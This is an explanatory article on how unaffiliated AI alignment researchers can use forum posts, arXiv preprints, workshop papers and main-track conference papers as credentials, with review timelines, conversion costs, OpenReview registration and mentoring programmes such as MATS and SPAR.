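# Workshop papers and arXiv preprints as entry credentials for independent alignment researchers

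## What are workshop papers and arXiv preprints, and what can they show about a researcher?

Workshop papers and preprints are two ways to publish research outside journals and official conference proceedings. A workshop paper is a paper, often short, accepted by the organisers of a one-day meeting on a particular topic at a larger conference. A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before it has passed peer review, the process in which other researchers judge a manuscript. Computer scientists usually post preprints on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online repository.

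AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers are independent, meaning they have no post at a university, laboratory or research organisation. They cannot cite an employer as evidence of competence, so they may have to rely on a workshop paper or preprint when they apply for posts, grants and training programmes.

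Much alignment work first appears as a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI; on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement; or on the Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site of LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, that site launched in October 2018 as a hub where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could find a way in. Part of the appeal of posting is speed, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, who had moved there from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Another complaint in that discussion is that experts talk about journal articles in private, whereas anyone can follow the argument under a post. An author who wants academics to cite the work, or who is applying to someone who never reads the forums, still has a reason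 to turn a post into a paper, though people disagree about whether this is worth the effort.

### Conferences, workshops and arXiv

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The best-known general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main track, whose reviewed papers appear in the official proceedings, and a set of workshops. ICLR, for instance, keeps its accepted papers on OpenReview, where most of these conferences and workshops handle submissions and reviews, and lists an ISBN for each recent year's proceedings.

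Main-track review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not know who the authors are and authors do not know who the reviewers are (ICML, 2026). This matters to an unaffiliated author because reviewers see no affiliation that could sway them for or against the paper. The anonymity is imperfect, however, because NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names during review and only instructs reviewers not to look for it (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026).

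*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) describes workshops as informal venues for discussing work in progress. Each workshop lasts a day, and its own organisers propose it, invite the speakers and select the papers. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning they do not appear in official proceedings, so authors can usually submit the same work elsewhere later. The NeurIPS main track allows such submissions, and reviewers who recognise a paper from a workshop must not mention this in their reviews.

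Workshops differ on whether they take papers already accepted or published elsewhere. NeurIPS does not want finished, already published papers at its workshops. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the call for papers for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what neural networks compute internally), invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted to the ICML main track. Two papers at the same workshop may therefore have passed very different levels of review.

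arXiv is not a conference or a journal. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991. It now holds more than three million articles in eight subject areas, charges authors nothing, and in 2026 became an independent nonprofit after decades at Cornell University. It does not peer-review anything. A newcomer may need an endorsement, which means that an established author vouches for them in the subject area, and every submission then goes through moderation, a check that it is scholarly, on topic and within arXiv's rules. Moderation is light by design. arXiv's page for *Volunteer moderators* gives screening ten papers in about ten minutes as a typical day's work, and a moderator who sees no problem simply does nothing and lets the paper through.

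Outsiders often read too much into a paper's presence on arXiv. Greg Morrisett of arXiv told FQxI, an institute that funds research on foundational questions in physics, that people sometimes cite a paper posted there and "take it as gospel", because being on the site can look like an official stamp.

### One project in four forms

Suppose an independent researcher tests a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to detect false statements. The probe works well in English but fails on Turkish prompts. The researcher finishes the experiments by mid-April 2026.

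A researcher can publish a forum post within hours of finishing the text, and no referee reads it beforehand. Commenters may find a serious flaw the same evening, or nobody may comment.

An academic may never find the post, because Google Scholar, the search engine that most researchers use to find papers and count citations, is not designed to index forums. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* restrict the index to sites that consist mainly of scholarly articles, and its software relies on hidden page tags, or on a paper-like layout, to identify title, author and date. The LessWrong post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that the forums offered no easy support for academic citation. In the discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described getting an entire personal website into Google Scholar with a handful of these hidden tags.

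Google Scholar indexes some blog posts anyway. Eve (2014) noticed in *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article* that a blog post entered the index once someone had cited it. In late 2022 a commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* counted about 48 indexed posts, a tiny part of the forum. Some appeared under the wrong titles. Another commenter's explanation was similar to Eve's, that Google found those posts because academics had cited them.

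To cite the post, another author has to treat it as a web page. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, does this in its publication list, where it enters a LessWrong piece as an online item with the site's name in place of a journal's. Pseudonyms make citation awkward. In a later thread, *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer was still asking for a citation tool, and a reply pointed out that the author list would sometimes consist of usernames.

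**The preprint.** The researcher now rewrites the post as a paper, obtains an endorsement if arXiv requires one, and submits it. According to *Availability of submissions*, if moderation raises no problem, a paper submitted on a Tuesday morning, US Eastern time, goes public at eight that evening, while one submitted late on a Friday waits until Monday. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only when the paper goes public and never backdates it, so the researcher gets a public date for the finding and other authors get a stable reference to cite.

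Google Scholar indexes arXiv and groups the versions of a work, so if a preprint later appears at a conference, Google Scholar combines the citations to both versions. A paper doesn't have to be on arXiv to be indexed, though. If an author puts a properly laid-out PDF on a personal website, Google's software should normally find it within several weeks.

For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS suggested a submission date of 29 August and required organisers to announce decisions by 29 September, so a researcher who submits a workshop paper waits about a month. ICML suggested 24 April for submissions and set a decision deadline of 15 May, three weeks later, although its Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed five weeks, from 8 May to 12 June. Workshop review is the first time anyone has a duty to read and judge the work. Zamzmi and colleagues told organisers to recruit enough reviewers for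 three reviews per paper, with nobody reviewing more than three papers, but a workshop that receives more submissions than expected may miss that target.

An accepted workshop paper may not be publicly available. NeurIPS lets workshop organisers decide whether to post accepted papers on OpenReview or elsewhere, and Google Scholar cannot index a paper with no public copy. Many authors therefore also post their papers on arXiv. Citations should name the workshop as well as the conference, because "NeurIPS 2026" alone on a CV would imply that the paper was in the main track. The NeurIPS 2026 style file on Overleaf has separate settings for workshop papers and prints the workshop's name in a footnote.

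The calendar for a main-track paper starts much earlier. NeurIPS required abstracts by 4 May 2026 and full papers by 6 May, and set 24 September as the decision date, twenty weeks later. Every author needed an OpenReview profile by the abstract deadline. OpenReview activates profiles immediately for people with an institutional email address but can take up to two weeks for others, so a researcher without one had to apply by about 20 April to be safe.

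Reviewers then assess up to nine pages of main text, and the authors reply in writing. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the discussion. If the paper is accepted, NeurIPS publishes it in the proceedings and makes the reviews public without the reviewers' names. At least one author must register for the conference, and someone must present the paper in person.

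The suggested workshop deadline fell almost four weeks before the main-track decision, so an author who wanted a workshop as a fallback had to submit to both. NeurIPS permits submitting to both because workshops are non-archival. If both accepted the paper, it was supposed to appear only in the main conference.

| Form | Who has checked it | Time from submission (2026) | In Google Scholar? | How others cite it |
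|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Nobody formally; commenters afterwards | Hours | Rarely, mostly once a paper has cited it | As a web page |
| arXiv preprint | A moderator, for topic and scholarly form | Usually a few days or less, longer if moderation holds it | Yes | By its arXiv identifier |
| Workshop paper | Reviewers, ideally three | Three to five weeks | Only if a public copy exists | By workshop and conference |
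| Main-track paper | Reviewers and an area chair, after a written reply | Twenty weeks at NeurIPS | Yes | As a paper in the proceedings |

### What an employer can infer

The findings about the probe are the same in all four forms, but the forms differ in how much a reader can conclude without redoing the work. Economists' standard way of thinking about this comes from Michael Spence, who modelled education as a signal in 1973. In his model, employers could learn something from a degree even if students learned nothing while earning it, provided that able people found it easier to get. Likewise, an employer learns something from a credential such as a workshop paper only if people who do good work get it more easily than people who do not.

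Some invented numbers show how this operates. Of 100 applicants, 20 do good research. Suppose that 60% of those 20 have a workshop paper, and 15% of the other 80. That makes 12 good researchers and 12 others, so an applicant with a workshop paper has a one-in-two chance of being good, up from one in five. In general,

odds after seeing the credential = odds before × (share of good researchers who have it ÷ share of the others who have it).

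Here the ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. If 60% of each group had such a paper, the ratio would be 1 and the employer would learn nothing from it, however much work it took.

The ratio for preprints will also move towards 1 if language models let anyone produce something that looks like a paper in an afternoon, because more of the weaker applicants will then have preprints. Morrisett had a broader worry about how scientists vet work and judge one another when he said that "the old ways are threatened".

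Independent researchers also face obstacles unrelated to the quality of their work, such as finding an endorser or paying to travel to an in-person meeting. Suppose these obstacles keep half of each group from getting the workshop paper. Six good researchers and six others now have one, so a researcher with a paper is as likely to be good as before. But the chance that an applicant without one is good rises from about 11% to about 16%. Employers should therefore count a missing paper less heavily against unaffiliated applicants.

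"Good work" covers several qualities, and the four forms are not equally informative about each. Any complete paper is decent evidence that the person finishes projects, since somebody had to run the last experiment, write up the limitations and format the references. A forum post may be just as complete, or it may be a quick note on a half-tested idea, and an employer has to read it to find out.

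A preprint is weak evidence that strangers judged the work sound. An arXiv moderator may have spent a minute on it, and arXiv does not expect endorsers to verify that a paper is correct. Workshop acceptance means that a few reviewers thought the work worth discussing, which is a lower bar than thinking it correct. Main-track acceptance is better evidence, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews, so an employer can see what the reviewers doubted. Forum comments are also strangers' judgements, sometimes from very capable readers, but nobody is assigned to read a post, so a lack of comments is hard to interpret.

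The formats also differ in how easily an employer can inspect the work. Forum posts and preprints are the easiest to inspect because they are online, and a workshop paper that its organisers never posted is the hardest. An employer who knows the field and has an hour to spare can read about the Turkish prompts, run the code if the researcher has shared it, and judge the work without relying on reviewers. Workshop acceptance adds little for that employer, but it matters more to someone sorting several hundred applications, who will not open most of the links.

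## What does it take to turn a forum project into a paper, and is it worth the time?

Turning a forum post into a paper usually takes more research as well as a new layout, even if the finding stays the same. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) is a guide by Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than twenty papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability. It covers how to get from results to a paper, which is usually the work left to do after a forum post.

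### From post to paper

Before rewriting anything, the author has to decide what to claim in the paper. Nanda recommends one to three specific claims with a common theme, since readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. A post about the probe that failed on Turkish prompts might report five loosely connected results and end by suggesting that such probes generally don't work outside English. Showing that would require more than one model and two languages. The researcher could instead claim that at least one probe that works in English fails in Turkish, since one trustworthy case is enough to show that. Narrowing the claim improves the research, because the author then knows which experiments are missing.

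The next step is to check prior work. Nanda suggests using a language model for a quick literature search, though reading the papers yourself is better, and wants authors to be explicit about which parts are new. Nanda's work on a network that plays Othello built on an earlier paper, whose author had already used non-linear probes to find a representation of the board inside the network. Nanda found it with simpler, linear probes, and had to take care not to claim credit for the rest. Forum authors can easily skip this step. David Manheim, who writes for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets, regrets putting one paper on arXiv without realising that Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it.

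For an empirical project, baselines and controls probably require the most new research. A baseline is the method people would otherwise use, and a control rules out a rival explanation. If a probe fails on statements translated into Turkish, for example, the translations might be poor or the model might not know the facts in Turkish. A native speaker could check a random sample of the prompts, and the researcher could ask the model the same questions directly. Training a second probe on Turkish statements would test whether the relevant information is in the activations. Any of these checks could overturn the finding or change its meaning.

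Nanda warns that authors tend to put more effort into their own method than into the baseline, so a baseline that performs poorly may only need better tuning. If a method has several new parts, the author should remove them one at a time to see which ones matter (ablation). Nanda also re-implements key experiments from scratch where possible, and distrusts exploratory results unless p is below 0.001 (chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than once in 1,000 tries).

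To write an honest limitations section, the author has to look for flaws and run tests for the worst of them. Nanda generally stops reading a bold paper after spotting a hole that the authors haven't checked. Releasing the code lets other people verify the finding. For a good release, Nanda recommends making sure the code runs on a fresh machine, writing instructions, and including a notebook that demonstrates the main parts.

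The remaining work is mostly presentation. The author writes an abstract, moves technical detail into appendices, converts links into academic citations and typesets everything in LaTeX, the system that most machine-learning researchers use. Nanda advises, only half jokingly, spending as much time on the abstract as on the introduction, the figures, or everything else put together, because far more people read the early parts. Formatting work such as adjusting margins doesn't help readers understand the result, but it is cheap to outsource. A few years ago Nanda was paying someone about $200 to put a forum post into LaTeX. AI tools now do some of this work, and Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing* (2026) documents a set of instructions that AI agents can use to draft papers and convert them between conference formats.

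That $200 did not get the post onto arXiv, which rejected a PDF Nanda had printed from the post and later the LaTeX version too. The post was about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The eventual paper rested on two claims: that Nanda had fully reverse-engineered a tiny network trained on modular addition, and that the circuit responsible forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement. Nanda supported them by analysing the network's weights and activations, intervening on its computations and designing measures that tracked the circuit during training. Nanda writes that it was really two papers squeezed into one page limit.

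### One conversion, hour by hour

The best record of how long it takes to turn a forum post into a paper comes from Issa Rice, who logged the time. The original post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), appeared on the Alignment Forum. It set out three possible reasons for prioritizing work on "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), and what critics would have to dispute in each. HRAD is a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff hoped that a better theory of reasoning and agency would help people build safe AI. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) expanded the post into a paper nineteen months later, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk.

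In a LessWrong discussion about whether forum posts belong on arXiv, Rice guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done during another project. Turning it into a paper took Rice 89 recorded hours. Manheim estimated a further 20 to 60, for a total of 109 to 149 hours, which Manheim rounded to about 150. By these estimates, the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

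Manheim thought that much of this time had improved the work because it went into further writing, figures and citations, but that switching to a more scholarly style and fighting with LaTeX margins and diagram code had not helped. Neither author said how many hours went to each kind of work, so we don't know how much time a better template or an AI assistant would have saved.

Comparing the two texts mostly supports Manheim's view. The paper keeps Rice's three reasons and much of the wording. Rice and Manheim added a fourth reason, that HRAD research has some value even if it isn't the top priority, which Rice had deliberately left out of the post. They also added a map of the field for outsiders, a section on people who doubt that AI alignment is a problem at all, and the objection that HRAD research might do harm by making AI more capable. A diagram shows how the arguments combine logically.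 They moved the long quotations from MIRI staff to an appendix.

Comments on the forum post directly shaped the paper. John Wentworth commented that his main goal was a theory able to predict arbitrary agents, and the paper cites this as evidence that someone holds the view. Ben Pace found the post's headings confusing, and the paper drops them. Three of the five people the paper thanks for feedback on the draft had already commented on the post.

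The paper leaves out some of the criticism made on the forum. Before becoming a co-author, Manheim had objected to Rice's definition of a "precise" theory as one that still works two or more levels away from the system it describes. The paper keeps the definition almost unchanged but adds a passage on how every abstraction loses detail. In a comment on the riceissa post, Vanessa Kosoy had argued that predicting arbitrary agents is too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. Hers is the best objection to that part of the paper, but Rice and Manheim don't mention it, although they cite other forum comments. They write that there seem to be no arguments in the literature aimed specifically at the prediction goal.

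Manheim described two other conversions. One was a paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. It began as a post by Scott Garrabrant, and several people then spent about 100 hours extending, typesetting and polishing it. The other was the summary report of a large project on modelling AI risk. It needed only a few dozen extra hours and a couple of thousand dollars for editing, partly because the team skipped LaTeX and pasted in screenshots of its diagrams.

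These figures all come from one person's circle, and only Rice's 89 hours came from a log. None of the three papers centres on machine-learning experiments, so an author who still has to run baselines will probably need a different amount of time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested in the same discussion that, as a rule of thumb, a post that took under 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go on arXiv. The HRAD paper took well under 300 hours, including the conversion, and arXiv accepted it.

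### The case for and against converting

People who favour turning forum projects into papers usually argue first that papers are easier to find and cite. A former research consultant who summarised evidence for companies and governments recalled that anything outside Google Scholar and the publication repositories was almost always left out. Being searchable helps an unaffiliated author more than a well-known one, because few people will look for the work by name. Citations are less useful to someone who needs a job soon. The Goodhart paper collected 7 in its first year and about 50 more later, while the HRAD paper had none on Google when Manheim compared them. Someone applying within a year of posting will probably have few citations or none to show.

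David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, made the argument about outside readers. He had urged safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine-learning venues. By Krueger's account, some replied that they could talk to one another and already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. That may be a fair answer from someone in an established group, but a newcomer doesn't have those contacts. Another participant had shown forum articles to machine-learning colleagues, who had never heard of the authors. Some of them couldn't judge claims that lacked a connection to code or mathematics. The experiments and definitions in a paper give such readers something to assess, even if they don't recognize the author's name.

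Krueger also suggested that funders make grants conditional on outputs that academics can read and evaluate. A critic replied that thousands of people already work under such conditions and doubted that adding a dozen more would change much. If a funder adopted the rule, an independent researcher living on grants would have little choice but to comply.

Opponents say forum comments arrive sooner than reviews and are often better, and Rice's post is good evidence for this. Those who replied included Rob Bensinger, who defended MIRI's work, and Rohin Shah, one of its main critics. Kosoy's objection was sharper than anything in the paper about prediction. But Rice was summarising a debate in which several of these people had taken part, so they had reason to reply. An unknown author with a probe and some Turkish prompts has no such audience and may learn more from a workshop reviewer.

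Whether it is worth the time is harder to answer. One researcher, who had spent two years working full-time on applying neuroscience to alignment without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it, argued that aiming for machine-learning conferences can halve the useful work done on some projects, or do worse if it changes what people choose to study. The researcher believed posts and direct contact had reached far more neuroscientists than papers would have. Manheim replied that few people are so proactive and that the researcher had a PhD. He said early-career people find it hard to be taken seriously without a record that others can assess more easily.

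Manheim is probably right about the credential, but at the upper estimate the HRAD conversion would still take nearly four full-time weeks, or fifteen weeks for somebody with a job and ten free hours a week. Rice and Manheim had a grant for it. Most unaffiliated authors would be working unpaid, and in the same time they could write at least five more posts like Rice's or run another experiment.

One commenter cited the economist Robin Hanson as proof that blogging can matter more than papers, since his roughly 3,000 posts have had more influence than his 100 or so academic publications. But Hanson is an established academic and doesn't need the posts as a credential.

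As a compromise, Manheim suggests putting the paper on arXiv and skipping peer review, at least at first. This saves the author months of dealing with referees, and they can still submit the paper to a journal later for feedback. Another participant, who works in mainstream machine learning and called conference reviewing "atrocious", gave similar advice. But the author gets no reviews this way and still has to write the paper, which accounts for most of the hours in Rice's case. An author who wants reviews can send the same manuscript to a workshop.

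For someone with no publications, turning one good project into a paper is probably worth the time. Manheim thinks everyone should do it at least once, because people who have never written a paper can't judge the trade-off and never learn the skill. An experimental project with a narrow claim is the best candidate. Posting it on a forum first makes sense, since comments are free and may expose a flaw before any time is spent on typesetting. The case for writing a second or third paper this way is weaker and depends on whether academics are the intended readers.

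### Programmes that help people publish

An independent researcher can get help with this work. EleutherAI, an open research community that organises on Discord, ran its first Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025. Apart Research, a remote AI safety organisation, runs weekend research sprints and offers longer support to the best teams. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs part-time participants with mentors for three-month projects. MATS is a funded twelve-week fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London.

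| Programme | Length | Main support | Output it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI summer programme | A summer event, then often months more | Mentors and teammates, but no budget | At least four workshop papers from 12 projects |
| Apart Research sprint | 48 hours | Expert feedback and $400 of computing per team | 485 reports from 45 sprints |
| Apart Studio | 4–6 weeks | Feedback and over $1,000 of computing per person | Some NeurIPS workshop papers |
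| Apart Fellowship | 4–6 months | Mentoring and over $5,000 of computing per person | 22 peer-reviewed publications, 105 fellows |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | A mentor and a closing Demo Day | "Most projects" lead to papers |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often extended by 6–12 months | Mentor, research manager, $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing | Over 215 publications, 631 alumni |

The figures measure different things. A team can finish a sprint report in a weekend. *Running the Bogota hub* describes one site where 25 of the 33 attendees submitted one, most of them with no previous AI safety research. Apart's 22 peer-reviewed publications went through much more selection. The 22 papers among 105 fellows also don't mean that a fifth of the fellows published, since papers usually have several authors and one person can be on more than one paper. Apart also published its numbers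 in an appeal for donations.

EleutherAI lists four papers from the event. The organisers accepted 142 people from more than 500 applicants, and 99 were still active at the end. The papers have 27 authors between them, some of whom may be mentors, so at most about one in five of those accepted became an author. For most of the participants who did, it was their first publication. Only one of the papers, on reducing false statements by language models, is close to AI safety. The others are about piano music, audio compression, and how models that process images handle space. Four papers is still a decent result for an event with no budget, and an author without an institution also gains co-authors, one of whom may be able to endorse the paper on arXiv.

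Apart has also tried sending sprint projects straight to a workshop. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes a January 2026 sprint on AI manipulation with over 500 participants and 70 submitted projects. The organisers of a Paris workshop invited the top teams to present posters less than seven weeks later. For a second sprint in April, the team expected more than 100 groups and proposed bringing three posters to a workshop on biosecurity. An invited poster is useful experience, but it shouldn't appear on a CV as a peer-reviewed workshop paper. Teams that want one can continue in the Studio, which offers templates, feedback sessions on request and weekly progress forms (Apart Research, *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*).

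SPAR lets mentors commit from 2 to 10 hours a week. According to its *Research program for AI risks*, most projects result in papers, and ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some, but the site gives no total. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, so "most" would mean over 65 papers from that round alone. It is presumably counting preprints and manuscripts that never went through review.

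MATS provides the most support. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, told MATS that his mentor advised him on research direction, arranged access to more models and computing, and introduced him to people who became collaborators. A research manager also helps each fellow define the project and keep it moving.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) reports that 203 of the 295 fellows in cohorts 5.0 to 8.1, or 69%, have at least one publication. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 do, but they had had about six months to publish, so that figure will probably rise.

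Those percentages overstate what MATS contributes, because it picks people who are likely to publish anyway. It made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers' scores for applicants' existing publication records were the strongest single predictor of later publication. Someone with no papers may gain more from the mentoring than a fellow who already has three, but the analysis can't show that without data on similar applicants MATS rejected.

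Researchers with conceptual projects may finish a programme with good work but nothing ready for a workshop. The MATS theory track accepts technical reports and conceptual write-ups as well as papers, and expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends.

A program's dates can matter as much as its mentoring. SPAR's spring 2026 round ended on 16 May, ten days after the NeurIPS main-track deadline and eight days after the one for the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, so a team that needed the full three months missed both. It then had fifteen weeks before the date NeurIPS suggested for workshop submissions. In that time, one person working ten hours a week could finish a conversion that took as many hours as Rice and Manheim's.

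## How do safety workshops review what they receive?

Organisers can invite papers only after the host conference has accepted their workshop, so authors tend to get less than two months' notice. ICML notified organisers on 20 March 2026. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, on aligning AI with people whose values conflict, published its call two days later with a deadline of 8 May. NeurIPS chose its workshops on 11 July, seven weeks before the suggested deadline of 29 August. Authors can't count on last year's workshop returning, because NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 454 valid proposals, and Zamzmi and colleagues gave no preference to workshops that had run before.

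The independent researcher whose probe failed on Turkish prompts finished the experiments in mid-April. That left about three weeks to write the paper for an ICML workshop.

### What organisers ask for

Many safety workshops take short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to eight or nine, not counting references and appendices. Examples include the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025, Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025, and Principled Design for Trustworthy AI at ICLR 2026, which covered interpretability, robustness and safety.

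| Workshop | Main text | Work invited | Overlap with other venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | Up to 4 or 9 pages | Anything that furthers the field | Took papers under review at NeurIPS |
| Actionable Interpretability, ICML 2025 | Up to 4 or 8 pages | New, unpublished work | Separate track for accepted ICML papers |
| ICLR 2026 workshop | Up to 4 or 9 pages | Original work on the listed topics | Rejected papers already accepted at an archival venue |
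| Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, ICML 2026 | 4 to 8 pages | Research, work in progress, position and policy papers | No rule in the call |

Four pages are enough for one finding and the checks that support it. The crucial checks belong in the main text because the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop told authors in 2024 that it didn't expect reviewers to read appendices. If the Turkish result depends on a native speaker having checked the translations, and only the appendix mentions this, a reviewer may assume that nobody checked them.

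Organisers publish little about how reviewers should weigh a paper. The organisers of the ICLR 2026 workshop and the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop listed topics and formats but no scoring criteria. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's criteria in 2024 were originality, technical strength and relevance to its topics. Neel (2025), in *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, asked authors to argue convincingly that their work improves our ability to understand networks through their internal states. That argument probably belongs in the introduction, since a reviewer has to find it quickly.

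Workshops are often more open than conferences to unusual work. In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited rigorous negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of poorly understood concepts, and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The call for the ICLR 2026 workshop didn't mention position papers, but the workshop accepted two papers labeled as such in their titles, along with a survey and several benchmarks. One accepted paper used linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and another tested the safety of language models in Thai cultural contexts, so the Turkish probe would have been on topic there.

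The NeurIPS main track also has a category for negative results, but NeurIPS warns authors that it expects the bar to be high. The closest match for someone who has reproduced another team's finding is at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* includes a special track for reproductions of established interpretability results, with a six-page limit.

Conceptual researchers have fewer options. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop invited philosophers and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, but a paper on the foundations of agency would still have had to fit the workshop's theme. ICML also publishes position papers in a separate track of its main conference. It judges them mainly on whether the position is compelling, so researchers without experiments can submit there too.

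Rules on AI-written text vary. NeurIPS lets main-track authors use any tool to prepare a paper but holds them responsible for all of it, including invented citations. They must describe a language model's role if it is an important or unusual part of the method. A NeurIPS 2026 workshop outside AI safety has stricter rules. In its *Instructions*, the organisers refuse AI-written submissions but allow AI help with editing and code. They don't say where editing ends and writing begins, so a paper might or might not be allowed if its author had a model draft whole paragraphs and then corrected them. Neither the ICLR 2026 workshop nor the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop included a rule on AI-written text in its call.

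### Opening an OpenReview account

NeurIPS requires workshops that accept papers to use OpenReview, and the ICLR and ICML workshops described here that gave submission instructions in 2026 also used it. People without an institutional email address may therefore wait up to two weeks for account moderation, as in the main track. In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop told such authors to open an account by 14 May for a deadline of 29 May. To leave the same amount of time before a deadline of 8 May 2026, an author had to register by about 23 April, barely a week after the Turkish experiments ended.

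On its help page *I am an Independent Researcher, how do I sign up?*, OpenReview tells unaffiliated people to select "Independent Researcher" as their current position. It then fills in the institution for them. They also need to list at least one other institution, such as a former employer or university, because OpenReview sends back profiles without one. Listing a past position as current can delay moderation.

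OpenReview recommends that people with jobs outside research use their company's email address and position. A software engineer who studies alignment in the evenings may therefore avoid the wait if OpenReview recognises the company's email domain. However, career history is public, so the profile will name the employer.

A complete profile helps moderators decide faster. *Signing up for OpenReview* says a valid homepage must show the person's name, affiliation and registration email. A personal site, GitHub page or Google Scholar profile can qualify, but a social media account under a screen name doesn't, so a pseudonymous LessWrong profile presumably wouldn't either. Applicants with no publications can leave that section blank. Someone who later gets an institutional address should add it to the pending profile instead of registering again, which *Expediting Profile Activation* warns often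 causes errors.

### Forum posts, preprints and anonymity

The Actionable Interpretability workshop, the ICLR 2026 workshop and the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop all used double-blind review, so authors had to remove their names from the manuscript. The ICLR and Pluralistic Alignment organisers set no rule in their calls about earlier public versions. When a call has no such rule, the host conference's main-track rules are the best guide.

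Under those rules, a public version doesn't break anonymity. NeurIPS allows signed preprints on personal websites and social media, which would seem to cover forum posts too. ICML also permits material elsewhere online, even if reviewers could use it to identify a paper's authors. Both conferences tell reviewers not to search for such material.

The manuscript must not identify the author. Someone converting a forum post should remove the acknowledgements, including thanks to commenters, and replace any link to a code repository that shows a username. NeurIPS advises authors to cite their own earlier work in the third person, and lets them submit an anonymised version of a preprint without citing the preprint. Aggressive advertising during review may break the policy, so it is safer to publish the forum post before submitting and not promote it again until after the decision.

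Anonymity probably protects forum authors less at a specialised workshop than in the main track. People who review interpretability papers are also likely to read interpretability posts, and a reviewer who saw the Turkish result on LessWrong in April will recognise it in May. Recognition could help a well-regarded author or hurt one whose post attracted criticism.

A forum post doesn't normally count as prior publication either. The ICLR 2026 workshop excluded papers already accepted at archival venues, and Zamzmi and colleagues exclude work published at other machine-learning conferences, but LessWrong is neither an archival venue nor a conference.

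### Who reviews the paper

Zamzmi and colleagues advise getting three reviews for every paper and giving no reviewer more than three papers, which requires at least as many reviewers as submissions. The *Instructions* mention more than 40 confirmed reviewers, each with at most three papers. Forty reviewers are enough for 40 papers. If 80 papers arrive, the organisers have to find 40 more reviewers, ask each reviewer to take more papers, or settle for fewer reviews per paper.

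Some organisers therefore recruit authors as reviewers. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop promised at least three reviewers per paper and required one author of each paper to agree to review, citing the high volume of submissions. If each paper supplies one reviewer and needs three reviews, each reviewer has to take three papers. A sole author has no co-author to take on this work, and the workshop's review period ran only from 8 to 22 May. An unaffiliated author with a full-time job should reserve several evenings for reviewing.

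Workshops can also ask for volunteer reviewers. In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked anyone who had written a paper in the field to volunteer, and in 2026 it again invited people to apply through a form. Both approaches bring in reviewers with up-to-date technical knowledge, but some may never have reviewed a paper, so the quality of a submission's three reviews is likely to vary.

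At a minimum, NeurIPS bars workshop organisers from helping to assess submissions from people at their own organisation. Organisers may not submit papers to their own workshop, and neither may anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them, such as their PhD students or postdocs. For the NeurIPS main track, personal conflicts include anyone who has co-authored original research with the person in the past three years.

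If workshop organisers apply the same definition, this rule could affect unaffiliated researchers who have been through a mentoring programme. Someone who published with a mentor last year couldn't submit to a workshop that mentor organises, even with a new paper written alone. That workshop may be the one closest to the researcher's topic, so it is worth checking who the organisers are before writing a paper for a particular workshop.

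NeurIPS also bars reviewers from using language models in its workshop process. Zamzmi and colleagues opted out of a main-track experiment that lets reviewers use an approved model on some papers. The ban is in their rules for workshop proposals, and they don't specify whether it also applies to people who review papers for an individual workshop. The main track's confidentiality rule forbids reviewers to share a submission with an unapproved model, which suggests that the ban should cover workshop reviewers too. Organisers can decide this themselves, and the *Instructions* prohibit AI-generated reviews.

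The ICML main conference was more permissive in 2026. One of its two policies banned reviewers from using language models, and the other allowed them to use one to understand the paper and polish their wording, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

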